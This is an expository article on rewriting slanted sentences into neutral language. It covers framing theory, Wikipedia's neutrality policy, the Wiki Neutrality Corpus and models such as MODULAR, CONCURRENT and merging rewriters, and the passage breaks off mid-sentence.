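# Neutralising Biased Text with Sentence-Level Rewriting Models

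## What framing bias is and what a neutral rewrite must keep

A neutralising rewriter is a language model that rewrites a slanted sentence in less loaded language and should keep the facts. Some rewriters merge two sentences about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Researchers have built these systems mostly for news and Wikipedia, largely in English and on US politics. The slant rarely involves a false statement. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Media Bias Detector* that journalists can choose details, tone and background that lead readers to one of several equally true conclusions, without writing anything that would fail a fact check. Media scholars call this framing bias.

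### Selection, salience and wording

Accounts of framing usually start from Entman's *Framing* (1993), which reduces the idea to selection and salience. To frame a situation is to pick out some aspects and make them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reports picked out civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

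Entman also retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it.

The two descriptions in that experiment are logically equivalent, and scholars disagree about whether "framing" should refer only to such cases. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses messages about smoking to distinguish equivalency framing from emphasis framing. "Quitting lengthens your life" and "continuing shortens your life" are equivalent, whereas a warning about the smoker's own health and a warning about the family's health emphasise different facts. A rewriter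 can swap equivalent wordings without changing the facts, but changing the emphasis usually means adding or removing a fact.

Researchers in natural language processing make a similar distinction between lexical and informational bias. Lexical bias comes from word choice, as when a writer says that a video game's play is "pilfered from" an earlier game when "based on" would do. Informational bias comes from the choice of facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Fox News report on Democratic presidential candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report, the findings of the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The article added that several candidates were using petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses. This detail would be harmless in an article about campaign methods, but here it suggests that the candidates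 were being opportunistic.

Fan and colleagues had annotators mark both kinds of bias in 300 articles, covering 100 events as reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Of 1,727 marked passages, 72 per cent were informational. Almost half of these were in quotations, where a source's opinion can stand in for the outlet's own. The exact share is uncertain because two annotators working separately often marked different passages and settled on a final set only by discussion. But if it is roughly right, most of the slant in ordinary news does not come from the wording. *NeuS* (2022), a study of neutral summaries of political news, describes the typical form of informational bias as material added to the key facts that changes the overall impression.

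### How a word slants a sentence

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) is an influential account of slanted wording. It draws on edits that Wikipedia editors made to remove bias, and sorts a sample of 100 into two classes, framing bias and epistemological bias. Framing bias means subjective or one-sided words, while epistemological bias means wording that makes a proposition seem more or less believable than it should.

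| Class | Cue | Share of edits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided term | 38% | liberated | captured |
| Framing | Subjective intensifier | 19% | fantastic | accurate |
| Epistemological | Entailment | 25% | murdered | killed |
| Epistemological | Assertive verb | 11% | claimed | stated |
| Epistemological | Hedge | 4% | will decrease | may have a lower rate |
| Epistemological | Factive verb | 3% | revealed | indicated |

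Their "framing bias" is much narrower than Entman's. Both of their classes concern wording and so fall under lexical bias, while later work on news, including *NeuS*, uses "framing bias" for both lexical and informational bias. The wider sense is more useful for judging rewriters because it includes informational bias, which rewriters may be unable to fix.

Epistemological bias often works through presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019), which proposed neutralising as a task for language models, uses the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" is a factive verb, meaning that it presupposes the truth of what follows. A reader could dispute a plain statement that McCain, a US senator, was unprincipled, but "exposed"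 presents the judgement as a settled fact that someone has discovered. One of the paper's models changed the verb to "described", so the headline still reports that somebody holds this view of McCain but no longer presupposes that it is true.

Framing can also bias readers against a statement. "Claimed" casts doubt on a statement that may be sound, so editors often change it to "stated".

### What Wikipedia asks of its editors

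Most of the training data for rewriters consists of corrections by Wikipedia editors, so Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy has become the working definition of neutrality. English Wikipedia adopted the policy in February 2001, as its first. Editors must attribute opinions to the people who hold them and must not present seriously contested assertions as fact. They should also avoid judgemental language, give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and state uncontested facts plainly, not as somebody's belief.

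Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) divide Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy into tone and due weight in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, a white paper written largely by Wikimedia Foundation staff. They consider due weight as important as tone and often much harder to assess, because an assessor has to know what the reliable sources say. The policy doesn't require a middle position, and an article that gave both sides equal room when one had far more support would violate it. Haider and colleagues count such false balance as a form of framing bias that passes for neutrality.

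Johnson and colleagues also stress that neutrality builds up over many edits, and that a single edit need not be neutral on its own. Developers, however, use the edits as separate before-and-after sentence pairs. A model can learn from these pairs how editors handle tone, but it can learn very little about due weight, which depends on how the whole article compares with its sources.

Models now also receive the policy more directly, through prompts. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text in Wikipedia editing, includes prompts that use passages of the policy as rewriting instructions. The policy is fairly stable. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, Risker (2026) reports that in June 2026 a working group proposed a short common standard for all language editions, and that the English policy already contained everything in it.

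### Two demands on one sentence

Pryzant and colleagues define the task as removing subjective bias from a sentence while keeping its meaning as close as possible to the original. In *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, Bang, Lee and Fung (2023) define the goal for systems that summarise several slanted articles as a text that retains the salient information with as little framing bias as possible. Both definitions require the output to have less slant and keep the same facts. Either requirement is trivial alone, because a rewriter can keep every fact by copying its input, or remove all slant by always writing "something happened".

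To judge whether a rewrite keeps the same facts, we need to know what counts as a fact in a sentence. This invented example contains several kinds: "The mayor's aides admitted on Tuesday that the reckless cuts had forced three clinics to close." It describes events (the cuts and the closures), actors and their action (the aides spoke), a quantity (three) and a date (Tuesday). It also attributes the information to the aides, claims that the cuts caused the closures, and conveys a degree of certainty by presenting the closures as having happened rather than as feared.

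A reasonable neutral version would be "The mayor's aides said on Tuesday that the cuts had led three clinics to close." This removes "reckless", replaces "admitted" with "said" and "forced" with "led", and keeps the rest. Saying that the closures "followed" the cuts would have dropped the causal claim, and leaving out the aides would have turned their statement into the reporter's own.

Attribution and certainty are the easiest of these to overlook, because changing them feels like changing the tone. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) prompted a model to make news headlines less emotional and suit them to a conservative style, while preserving all facts. In one case the model turned an accusation about President Trump and the Civil Rights Act into a report that Trump's stance was "viewed as" permitting discrimination, and its summary described what a change in hiring rules "could permit". The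 study classes this as reframing with no factual content added or removed. On a stricter reading, the rewrite made a different claim, because it attributed the accusation to unnamed observers and made the consequence less certain. Which reading is right depends on whether the original's confidence was justified, which can't be determined from the headline alone.

A rewrite can similarly remove the actor. Fan and colleagues mention changing active clauses to passive ones as a way to reduce lexical bias, but this can turn "officers fired tear gas" into "tear gas was fired", which leaves out who fired it.

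### Where the demands collide

Some loaded words carry facts. Recasens and colleagues give the sentence "After he murdered three policemen, the colony proclaimed Kelly a wanted outlaw", in which an editor changed "murdered" to "killed". Murder is unlawful and premeditated killing, so the edit removes information about what happened. In another of their examples, an engineer "who was coerced into accepting a plea bargain" becomes one who "accepted" it, and the reader no longer learns that the engineer was unwilling. Bang and colleagues illustrate lexical bias with "protest" and "riot". These can be rival labels for one event, but replacing "riot" with "protest" can also remove the information that the event was violent.

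If reliable sources dispute the coercion, it is right to remove it as a statement of fact, though attributing the claim to a source would keep more of the information. If nobody disputes it, the edit deletes a fact and makes the sentence less accurate.

Presuppositions raise the same difficulty. According to Recasens and colleagues, a factive verb such as "revealed" is unbiased when the relevant community accepts the proposition it presupposes as true, and biased when only people with one viewpoint do. "The audit revealed that money was missing" is neutral if money was missing, and a rewriter that has learned to replace "revealed" with "alleged" would add unwarranted doubt.

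Wikipedia's policy also rules out attributing every claim as a precaution. Johnson and colleagues cite "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as biased language because it presents a fact as an opinion. The correct edit therefore depends on the facts and the sources, and two sentences with identical grammar may need opposite edits.

It is hard to judge whether a rewrite is less slanted because people's ratings depend on what they understand by bias. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 US participants six news articles each from a pool of 300 and varied the definition of bias that the participants applied. Mean ratings of "linguistic bias" on a six-point scale were 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned how grammar assigns agency, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer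 explanations of the same concept made little difference.

Four language models did the same task, and their mean ratings of linguistic bias changed by more than a full point when the definition changed. Even people who used the same definition agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha for linguistic bias, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.17. A claim that a rewriter "removed the bias" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the raters used.

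### What a single sentence cannot supply

Lexical bias usually lies within the sentence, where an editor can often repair it, but informational bias mostly depends on context outside the sentence. Fan and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or a biasing aside, and they settled such cases by checking how the other outlets had covered the event. If another article included the detail too, it was probably relevant. A rewriter given only one sentence can't make this comparison. If it deleted the clause about email addresses, it would be removing a true statement based on a guess about why the writer included it.

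Omission is harder still, since the sentence contains no trace of what is missing. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) counts an article as biased by omission if it lacks content about some party to the event and other articles include that content. In *Computational Analysis and Mitigation of Textual Media Bias*, Chen (2023) concludes that each type of bias needs its own kind of rewrite, and that correcting bias in what the writer selected requires new information. For example, an article that says only that undocumented workers cause security issues becomes more balanced when it also reports that such workers pay taxes. Rewording the original sentence cannot add that fact, and a model that supplied it from memory would violate the requirement to keep the same facts.

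Merging sentences or articles from opposing sides helps because each source may contain what the other left out. *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias* (2023) combines left-leaning and right-leaning reports into one neutral set of events, but notes that an important event may be absent from both. Centrist outlets cannot simply serve as the standard either, because their reports also reflect editorial judgement.

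### Models and measures

Many rewriters are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the source text into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole output $Y$ for a source $X$ is the product of the probabilities at each step,

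$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Fine-tuning means taking a model that already has general training in language and training it further on examples of one task. For neutralising, the examples usually form a parallel corpus, a collection of biased texts each paired with a neutral counterpart. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the human-written neutral version becomes more probable. The model thereby picks up whatever the editors tended to do, including any habit of turning "murdered" into "killed".

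A large language model is a much bigger network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, and usually train further to follow instructions. It can attempt a rewrite from a prompt alone, or developers can fine-tune it too.

Researchers often score the output by comparing it with a reference text, a neutral version written by a person. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE is a family of similar measures that puts more weight on how much of the reference the output recovers. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words, so a synonym can count as a near match. Bang and colleagues prefer it for checking whether information has been kept, because a good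 neutral rewrite has to change some words.

None of these measures directly tests for slant. For that, many researchers use a neutrality classifier, a model trained to label text as biased or neutral. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for machine-generated news, follows the usual practice of reporting both kinds of measure. Its two rewriting models reached a ROUGE-L of about 0.96 against neutral references, and the classifier's estimate of the probability of bias fell by 82 to 85 per cent. However, a rewrite that swapped "murdered" for "killed" could score well on both measures.

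## Rewriters trained on Wikipedia editors' corrections

Training a rewriter takes a parallel corpus of tens of thousands of sentence pairs. Few people write such pairs on purpose, but Wikipedia produces them as a by-product, because the site stores past versions of its articles and editors often note why they made a change. Pryzant and colleagues collected sentences that editors had rewritten to make them more neutral, and trained two models on them. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still train rewriters on the data.

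### From edit history to sentence pairs

The researchers searched the history of English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2019 and found 423,823 revisions that editors had justified by reference to the neutral point of view policy. Many of these revisions did other things as well, so the researchers threw out any that

- changed more than one sentence;
- changed fewer than four characters, or more than half of the words;
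- consisted mainly of proper nouns;
- corrected spelling or grammar;
- added references or links;
- altered only tables, punctuation or similar elements.

They then matched old sentences to new ones. A program used BLEU to score each sentence against nearby sentences in the other version and kept the best match. Finally, the researchers dropped the pairs whose sentences differed most in length.

The Wiki Neutrality Corpus contains 181,496 pairs, each made up of a biased sentence and an editor's revision of it. The average biased sentence has 28 words, of which the editor revised four. In 55,503 pairs, or 31 per cent, the editor changed or deleted a single word. The corpus also contains 385,639 neutral sentences, which appeared next to a revised sentence but which the editor did not change.

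The filters made the data cleaner, but they also discarded edits that add a sentence and cite a source for it, which is how editors often correct a one-sided selection of facts. Most of the remaining edits reword text within a sentence, so a model can learn little about informational bias from the corpus.

The researchers labelled 500 of the pairs by hand according to type of bias. They used the two classes from Recasens and colleagues, framing and epistemological bias, and added demographic bias, meaning wording that presupposes something about a gender, race or other group. Framing bias, in the narrow sense of one-sided wording, accounted for 57.7 per cent. In one pair, "the deepest game in the world" became "one of the deepest games". Another 25.0 per cent were epistemological, as when books "revealing" a world conspiracy became books "alleging" one. Demographic bias made up 11.7 per cent,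 including a sentence that assumed a lead programmer was a man. The remaining 5.6 per cent were noise, pairs in which the edit had nothing to do with bias.

The true share of noise may be higher. For *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) extracted a similar corpus by nearly the same method and had trained annotators check 4,099 pairs. In 699 of these (17 per cent), the annotators found no bias in the original sentence. Because the extraction methods were so similar, the difference probably lies in how strictly people judged the edits. On either figure, a model trained on such data learns partly from edits that do not remove any bias.

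People who had been editing for less than a month made 15 per cent of the neutralising edits, compared with 34 per cent of a random sample of edits. Pryzant and colleagues take this as a sign that neutralising is hard and that newcomers tend to leave it to others.

### How MODULAR edits a sentence

The first of the two models, MODULAR, consists of a tagger that finds biased words and an editor that rewrites the sentence. The researchers trained the two parts separately and then together.

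The tagger uses BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words, which produces a vector $b_i$ for the meaning of the $i$-th word in its context. The tagger adds a second vector, $e_i$, which it computes from lists of hedges, factive verbs, assertive verbs and subjective words like those of Recasens and colleagues. It combines the two into a probability that the word is biased:

$$p_i = \sigma(b_i W^b + e_i W^e + b).$$

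The parameters $W^b$, $W^e$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For training, a word is labelled biased if the editor changed or removed it, and neutral otherwise. The tagger also receives the article's topic, because neutralising edits are more common in history and politics than in meteorology.

The editor is an encoder-decoder model built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. The encoder produces a vector $h_i$, called a hidden state, for each source word, and the decoder can copy words from the source. Before using any biased sentences, the researchers trained the decoder on the corpus's neutral sentences. They moved words up to three places, dropped about a quarter of them and trained the model to restore the original sentence.

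A single learned vector $v$, which the researchers call the join embedding, connects the two parts. The system adds it to each hidden state in proportion to the tagger's probability:

$$h_i' = h_i + p_i v.$$

If the tagger classifies a word as harmless, $p_i$ is close to 0 and the decoder receives an almost unchanged hidden state. If $p_i$ is close to 1, the hidden state carries nearly all of $v$. Because the parts train together, the decoder learns to rewrite or drop words that carry a lot of $v$ and to copy the others.

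In one test, the researchers replaced the tagger's probabilities with their own to see whether a user could steer the system. The test sentence said that a term "has often been misapplied to those who are merely clean-cut". If $p_i$ is 1 for "merely" and 0 for every other word, only the hidden state for "merely" changes, from $h_i$ to $h_i + v$. With "merely" as the target, the model left out that word and copied everything else, so the sentence ended "those who are clean-cut". When the researchers selected "misapplied" instead, the model produced "has often been shown to those who are merely clean-cut".

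In the second case the model changed the right word, but the result makes no sense and no longer reports that people misuse the term. The design helps explain this, because the vector $v$ is the same for every word and so marks only where to edit, not what to write. The decoder must infer the replacement from the rest of the sentence and the edits in its training data.

To train the joined system, the researchers adjusted the usual objective of making the human version probable:

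$$\text{loss} = c - \sum_t \lambda_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X).$$

Here $X$ is the biased sentence, $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the editor's version, and $c$ is a penalty that discourages repetition. The weight $\lambda_t$ is 1.3 for a word that does not occur in the source and 1 for every other word. A model can get nearly every word right just by copying, so a mistake on the one new word is penalised more. The adjustment is small. In a 26-word sentence, it raises the new word's share of the total weight from 3.8 to 4.9 per cent. The weighting has no effect when the editor only deleted a word, because there is no new word.

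### CONCURRENT, a model without a tagger

The second model, CONCURRENT, has no separate tagger, so it has to learn which words are biased as part of learning to rewrite. BERT encodes the original sentence, and the same type of decoder writes the neutral sentence from BERT's vectors. The researchers gave the decoder the same preliminary training on neutral text and used the same weighted objective.

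This makes CONCURRENT simpler to train and run, but harder to inspect. With MODULAR, a user can look at the probabilities to see which words the system flags as biased, and can override those choices. CONCURRENT doesn't produce these probabilities, so a user sees only the finished sentence.

### How often the models matched the editor

The researchers trained and tested only on the single-word pairs, using 53,803 for training, 700 for development and 1,000 for testing. Their strictest measure was the share of outputs that matched the Wikipedia editor's sentence exactly.

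| System | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Basic encoder-decoder | 24.01% |
| With the weighted objective | 24.10% |
| With preliminary training on neutral sentences as well | 34.76% |
| With the tagger as well (MODULAR) | 45.80% |
| With BERT as encoder instead of the tagger (CONCURRENT) | 44.87% |
| Tagger alone, always deleting the word it finds | 38.19% |

Most of the improvement came from the neutral sentences and from BERT, in either of its two roles. The weighted objective alone added almost nothing on this measure. General methods for changing a text's style did much worse, at 10 and 15 per cent.

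In the last row of the table, a program that can only delete words matched the editor in 38 per cent of the test pairs, so in at least that share the editor had only deleted a word. A model trained on these pairs will therefore learn that deletion is often the right answer. Pryzant and colleagues noticed that their models tended to delete words they should have replaced.

Finding the biased word was easier than replacing it. In 75.9 per cent of sentences, MODULAR's tagger ranked the word the editor had changed as the most likely to be biased. Crowdworkers given the same task picked the editor's word 54.3 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the tagger because, unlike the crowdworkers, it had trained on about 50,000 examples of what Wikipedia editors object to.

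In the researchers' examples, the model also shows some sensitivity to context. In a sentence about a boxing match, it removed "magnificent" from the description of a knockout but kept "dominant" for the winner's performance. In a sentence about Jewish history, it deleted "dominant" from "other dominant peoples".

### What human raters thought

Exact-match scoring is strict because a sentence can have several good neutral versions, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare original and rewritten sentences without knowing which was which. About half of the 30,000 people who applied passed a short test on recognising subjective wording. Raters scored bias and fluency from −2 to 2, with a negative bias score meaning the rewrite seemed less biased than the original. They scored the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

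Besides Wikipedia, the researchers tried the models on partisan books and magazine articles, headlines from news sites with a known slant, and campaign speeches by Donald Trump.

| Text | Version | Bias | Change in meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | MODULAR | −0.467 | 0.996 | −0.078 |
| Wikipedia | CONCURRENT | −0.423 | 0.758 | 0.132 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors | −0.551 | 1.128 | −0.077 |
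| Partisan books | MODULAR | −0.509 | 0.882 | −0.041 |
| Partisan books | CONCURRENT | −0.184 | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Headlines | MODULAR | −0.511 | 1.169 | −0.460 |
| Headlines | CONCURRENT | −0.393 | 0.752 | −0.141 |
| Trump speeches | MODULAR | −0.563 | 1.052 | −0.353 |
| Trump speeches | CONCURRENT | −0.127 | 0.757 | −0.117 |

On Wikipedia text, MODULAR reduced bias about 85 per cent as much as the editors did, and CONCURRENT about 77 per cent as much. The absolute effects are modest. Even the editors' corrections moved the average rating by just over half a point on a scale from −2 to 2.

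MODULAR's reduction in bias held up outside Wikipedia, but its fluency fell for headlines and speeches. CONCURRENT lost much of its effect, and its bias scores for partisan books and speeches were too close to zero to rule out chance. The three sample rewrites from these texts are mixed. "Zuckerberg claims" became "Zuckerberg says", a change a careful copy editor might make. But CONCURRENT also turned "Activists have filed a lawsuit" into "Critics have filed a lawsuit", which changes the description of the people who sued but isn't clearly more neutral. In the third, it replaced "amazing Americans" with "some Americans", while MODULAR deleted the adjective.

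MODULAR removed more bias than CONCURRENT in every kind of text, but it also changed the meaning more. On Wikipedia text, the editors removed the most bias and changed the meaning the most. Taken at face value, the meaning-change scores of 1.128 for the editors and 0.758 for CONCURRENT imply that the model preserved meaning better than the editors it was imitating.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. CONCURRENT may have changed less, since an unchanged sentence keeps its meaning. Raters may also have counted the removal of an attitude as a change in meaning. Someone who compares "exploitation" with "use" is unlikely to call them identical, however neutral "use" is. A scale from "identical" to "totally different" can't distinguish a lost fact from a lost slant, although the task depends on that distinction. Raters also agreed less about meaning than about bias or fluency.

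### Errors that were not errors

Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 Wikipedia test sentences that counted as errors because their models' output differed from the editor's. In 38 per cent, the model had changed nothing. For example, it left "upgraded" in a sentence about Hotmail accounts moving to Outlook, where the editor had written "changed". In 42 per cent, the model made a different edit from the editor's. Another 12 per cent were garbled, such as an output with "may may terrorism". In the remaining 8 per cent, the pair of original and edited sentences was itself noise. One editor, for instance, had replaced "Battle of Bassorah" with "Battle of the Camel", another name for the same battle.

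The researchers judged that 80 per cent of the differing edits still neutralised the sentence, as did most of the outputs for noisy pairs. Together, these acceptable outputs make up about 40 per cent of the supposed errors. If that share held for the whole test set, roughly two-thirds of the outputs would be acceptable, compared with the 46 per cent that matched exactly. The estimate is rough because it rests on 50 cases that the models' own developers assessed.

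The models had particular trouble with edits that replace factive and assertive verbs. Pryzant and colleagues suggest combining rewriting with fact-checking, so that a system would leave the verb alone when its presupposition is true. Neither of their models could check this.

### Beyond single words

Pryzant and colleagues expected single-word edits to be among the simplest cases of bias. Zhong and colleagues tested this by running the released MODULAR model on sentences in which editors had often changed several words or phrases. Exact matches fell to 13.76 per cent. Raters judged that MODULAR changed the meaning as much as the editors did (1.074 for both) but removed only about half as much bias (−0.313, compared with −0.578).

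Zhong and colleagues also trained several models on about 211,000 pairs that included multi-word edits. The best at reducing bias was BART, an encoder-decoder model with extensive general training in restoring damaged text. Its bias score of −0.588 was about the same as the editors'. Oddly, its score for change in meaning was again lower than theirs, at 0.753, and this time the difference can't be explained simply by the model removing less bias. BART's output matched the editor's exactly in only 17.84 per cent of cases. In a sample of 100 outputs from BART and MODULAR, 30 per cent contained no change and 12 per cent were more biased than the original.

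One reason for the difference in meaning may be that editors know things that the sentence doesn't contain. In the *WIKIBIAS* data, an editor changed "considerable support for nuclear power" to "some business support for investigating nuclear power". Similarly, in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a claim that a new downtown "will bring back" something became a claim that "its promoters hope" it will. These may be excellent corrections, but the editors must have learned about the businesses and the promoters from outside the sentence.

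Editors' changes are a problematic standard when they add facts missing from the original sentence, such as who holds a hope it mentions. If a model given only that sentence writes "its promoters hope", the output can count as an exact match even though the model had no source for the attribution. If it attributes the hope to nobody in particular, the output counts as wrong. Training on such pairs rewards adding plausible details, which conflicts with the requirement to keep the same facts. Pairs that differ by a single word largely avoid this problem because one word leaves little room for new information, but they exclude most of what editors do.

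Later researchers mostly worked on longer edits. Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023) fine-tuned a large pre-trained model to correct bias beyond a single word, using several sources of biased writing so that it would handle unfamiliar styles better. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) compared large language models with Wikipedia editors, using a more representative set of edits than the single-word pairs.

### Rewriting without pairs

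Biased sentences outside Wikipedia rarely come with a neutral version for a model to learn from. News organisations, for example, do not publish less slanted drafts alongside their articles. Two systems from 2021 avoided the need for such pairs by training on texts that had only labels, such as "liberal" or "conservative".

*Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) defines a text as neutral with respect to an attribute if a classifier can't predict the attribute from it. The work mainly used reference letters for applicants to a graduate programme, and the attributes were the applicant's gender and nationality. The system trains a classifier to predict the attribute, masks the words the classifier relies on most, and fills the gaps with a BART model.

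By itself, BART may well fill a gap with another revealing word. The system therefore adjusts the decoder's hidden states while it is writing, in the direction that reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ntrl}} = -\sum_{a \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \log p(a \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten sentence and $C$ is the set of possible values of the attribute. The quantity is lowest when the classifier considers all values equally likely. With two values, it is 0.69 if the classifier is split evenly and 1.20 if it is 90 per cent sure of one of them. The system alternates between these adjustments and ordinary text generation, which keeps the sentence fluent.

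For gender, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92 per cent on the original sentences to 52 per cent on the rewritten ones, close to chance. Both the masking and the adjustments were necessary. Without the adjustments, accuracy fell only to 75 per cent. Without the masking, it fell to 50 per cent, but the output had almost nothing in common with the source.

The full system changed a remark that a course "made this lovely girl really popular in classroom" to "made this young student really shine in classroom". The rewrite removes the student's gender, but it also calls the student young, which the original did not do explicitly, and replaces being popular in class with shining there, which is different.

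He and colleagues did not test their method on partisan slant, and their definition of neutrality probably would not carry over to it. A sentence can be full of opinion without revealing which party its author supports. The opposite problem seems worse. If only conservative outlets report a certain fact, the classifier can use it to identify the text's side, and the system would try to remove it as bias even though it is true.

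*A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity of News* (Liu, Jia and Vosoughi, 2021) describes a system that rewrites headlines and whole articles. A detector picks out the sentences that contribute most to an article's classification as liberal or conservative, and the system rewrites only those.

The rewriting part consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator rewrites a sentence to fit a requested label, and a discriminator tries to tell real sentences from generated ones. Three further penalties guide the generator:

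$$\mathcal{L}_G = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_1 + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_2 + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_3.$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ concerns fluency and measures how badly the generator restores a sentence from its shuffled words. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is meant to preserve the content. The generator turns, for example, a liberal sentence into a neutral one and then back into a liberal one, and the penalty grows with the difference between the result and the original. $\mathcal{L}_3$ is high when the discriminator doesn't assign the requested label to the output.

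The content penalty discourages the generator from losing facts, because it would have to recover them when converting the neutral sentence back. But the penalty isn't applied to the neutral sentence directly, so a detail that is added to the neutral version and removed when converting back is not penalised.

This may help explain one of the published samples, in which the system changed "Senate approves budget in crucial step for Trump's tax overhaul" to "Senate narrowly Approves budget, paving way for tax reform". The rewrite adds that the vote was narrow, which may or may not be true, and replaces "overhaul" with "reform", arguably a more favourable word. In another sample, the system removed a reference to a path to citizenship from a headline about Trump's immigration plan, and changed "Concessions From Democrats" to "Tough Concessions" that the plan "Demands".

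Liu and colleagues compared their system with Pryzant and colleagues' system on headlines. A separate classifier labelled 59 per cent of the newer system's rewrites of liberal headlines as neutral, against 48 per cent for the older system. For conservative headlines, the figures were 61 and 45 per cent. The comparison favours the newer system because it was trained to match political labels of this kind, whereas the older one was trained to match Wikipedia's idea of neutral wording. The labels are also a weak guide to neutrality. For full articles, the researchers based them on the political leanings of each outlet's audience, so "neutral" meant resembling an outlet with a politically mixed readership.

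The results from human readers were less clear. In the neutralising part of the study, 152 people rated headlines and articles on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), with 4 as the midpoint. The average rating moved from 3.55 to 4.24 for liberal headlines and from 4.72 to 4.16 for conservative headlines. For conservative articles it barely changed, from 4.53 to 4.38. None of these changes was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. When readers saw both versions side by side, however, 86 per cent on average considered the rewritten one less biased. People reading ordinary news see only one version, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide to the effect of rewriting.

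### The corpus in a system of 2026

Despite these alternatives, the Wikipedia pairs remain in use. *AutoJourn* applies them to news written by a language model. A user selects a Reddit discussion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o identifies the topics and drafts opinions for and against. The model then summarises each side, merges the two summaries and expands the result into an article. The prompt for this last step asks for an engaging text with an attention-grabbing headline, which does little to encourage restrained language.

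A classifier trained on labelled news sentences marks the biased sentences in an article. For each one, BART or a small variant of T5, both pre-trained encoder-decoder models fine-tuned on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, proposes a neutral version. If the proposal isn't neutral enough, the system asks a GPT model to rewrite the sentence. This fallback raised the reduction in bias from 85 to 92 per cent, as measured by the same classifier that marks the sentences. The user can compare the two versions and decide whether to insert the new one.

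Like MODULAR, *AutoJourn* has one component that looks for bias and another that removes it, and a person can intervene. But *AutoJourn*'s detector selects whole sentences without marking which words the rewriter should change.

In a sample report on an article about trade between the United States and China, the rewriter shortened "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics", a type of deletion that is very common in the training data. It also replaced "serves as a poignant example of" with "illustrates", which loses nothing of substance. The detector marked a third sentence as biased with a confidence of 0.67. This long sentence described the "careful blend of diplomacy, economic foresight, and adaptive strategies" that US-China relations would require. The rewriter only deleted "careful" and changed "US-China" to "us-china".

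## Merging a left-leaning and a right-leaning sentence into one

A merging rewriter can compare two opposing accounts of an event before writing its own, whereas rewriters trained on Wikipedia corrections work on one sentence at a time. *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias* describes a merging rewriter within a larger system that turns a left-leaning and a right-leaning article into one network of events. The rewriter is meant to reduce lexical bias, while a separate step deletes events to reduce informational bias.

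### From two articles to one sentence

The system scores the sentences in each article for importance and keeps the top few. It treats each sentence as the report of one event and estimates the order of the events. A matching model, trained to recognise reports of the same event in different documents, then compares the left article's sentences with the right article's. When the best match for a sentence scores above a threshold, the system passes both sentences to the rewriter, which replaces them with a single one. Sentences without a match keep their original wording, so any slanted wording remains when only one side reports a fact.

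The rewriter is a BART model fine-tuned on headlines from AllSides, a US website that shows how left, centre and right outlets covered the same story. For each story, the model receives the left and right headlines and learns to produce the centre outlet's headline.

The researchers had no collection of matched sentences from left, right and centre articles, so they used headlines as a practical substitute. They argue that headlines belong to the same genre as the sentences to be merged and are about as long. The article texts used for testing do not include the headlines, although a headline usually repeats its article's main point. On the 10% of the data held back for validation, the model's output scored a ROUGE-L of 32.96 out of 100 against the centre headlines.

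After merging, the system prunes the network. The aim is to remove events that an outlet included only to steer its readers, but the researchers had no labels for such events. They therefore compared the merged network with the centre outlet's article on the same story. If an event closely resembled one in the centre article, they labelled it as worth keeping, and otherwise as one to delete. They then trained a graph convolutional network to predict these labels without seeing the centre article:

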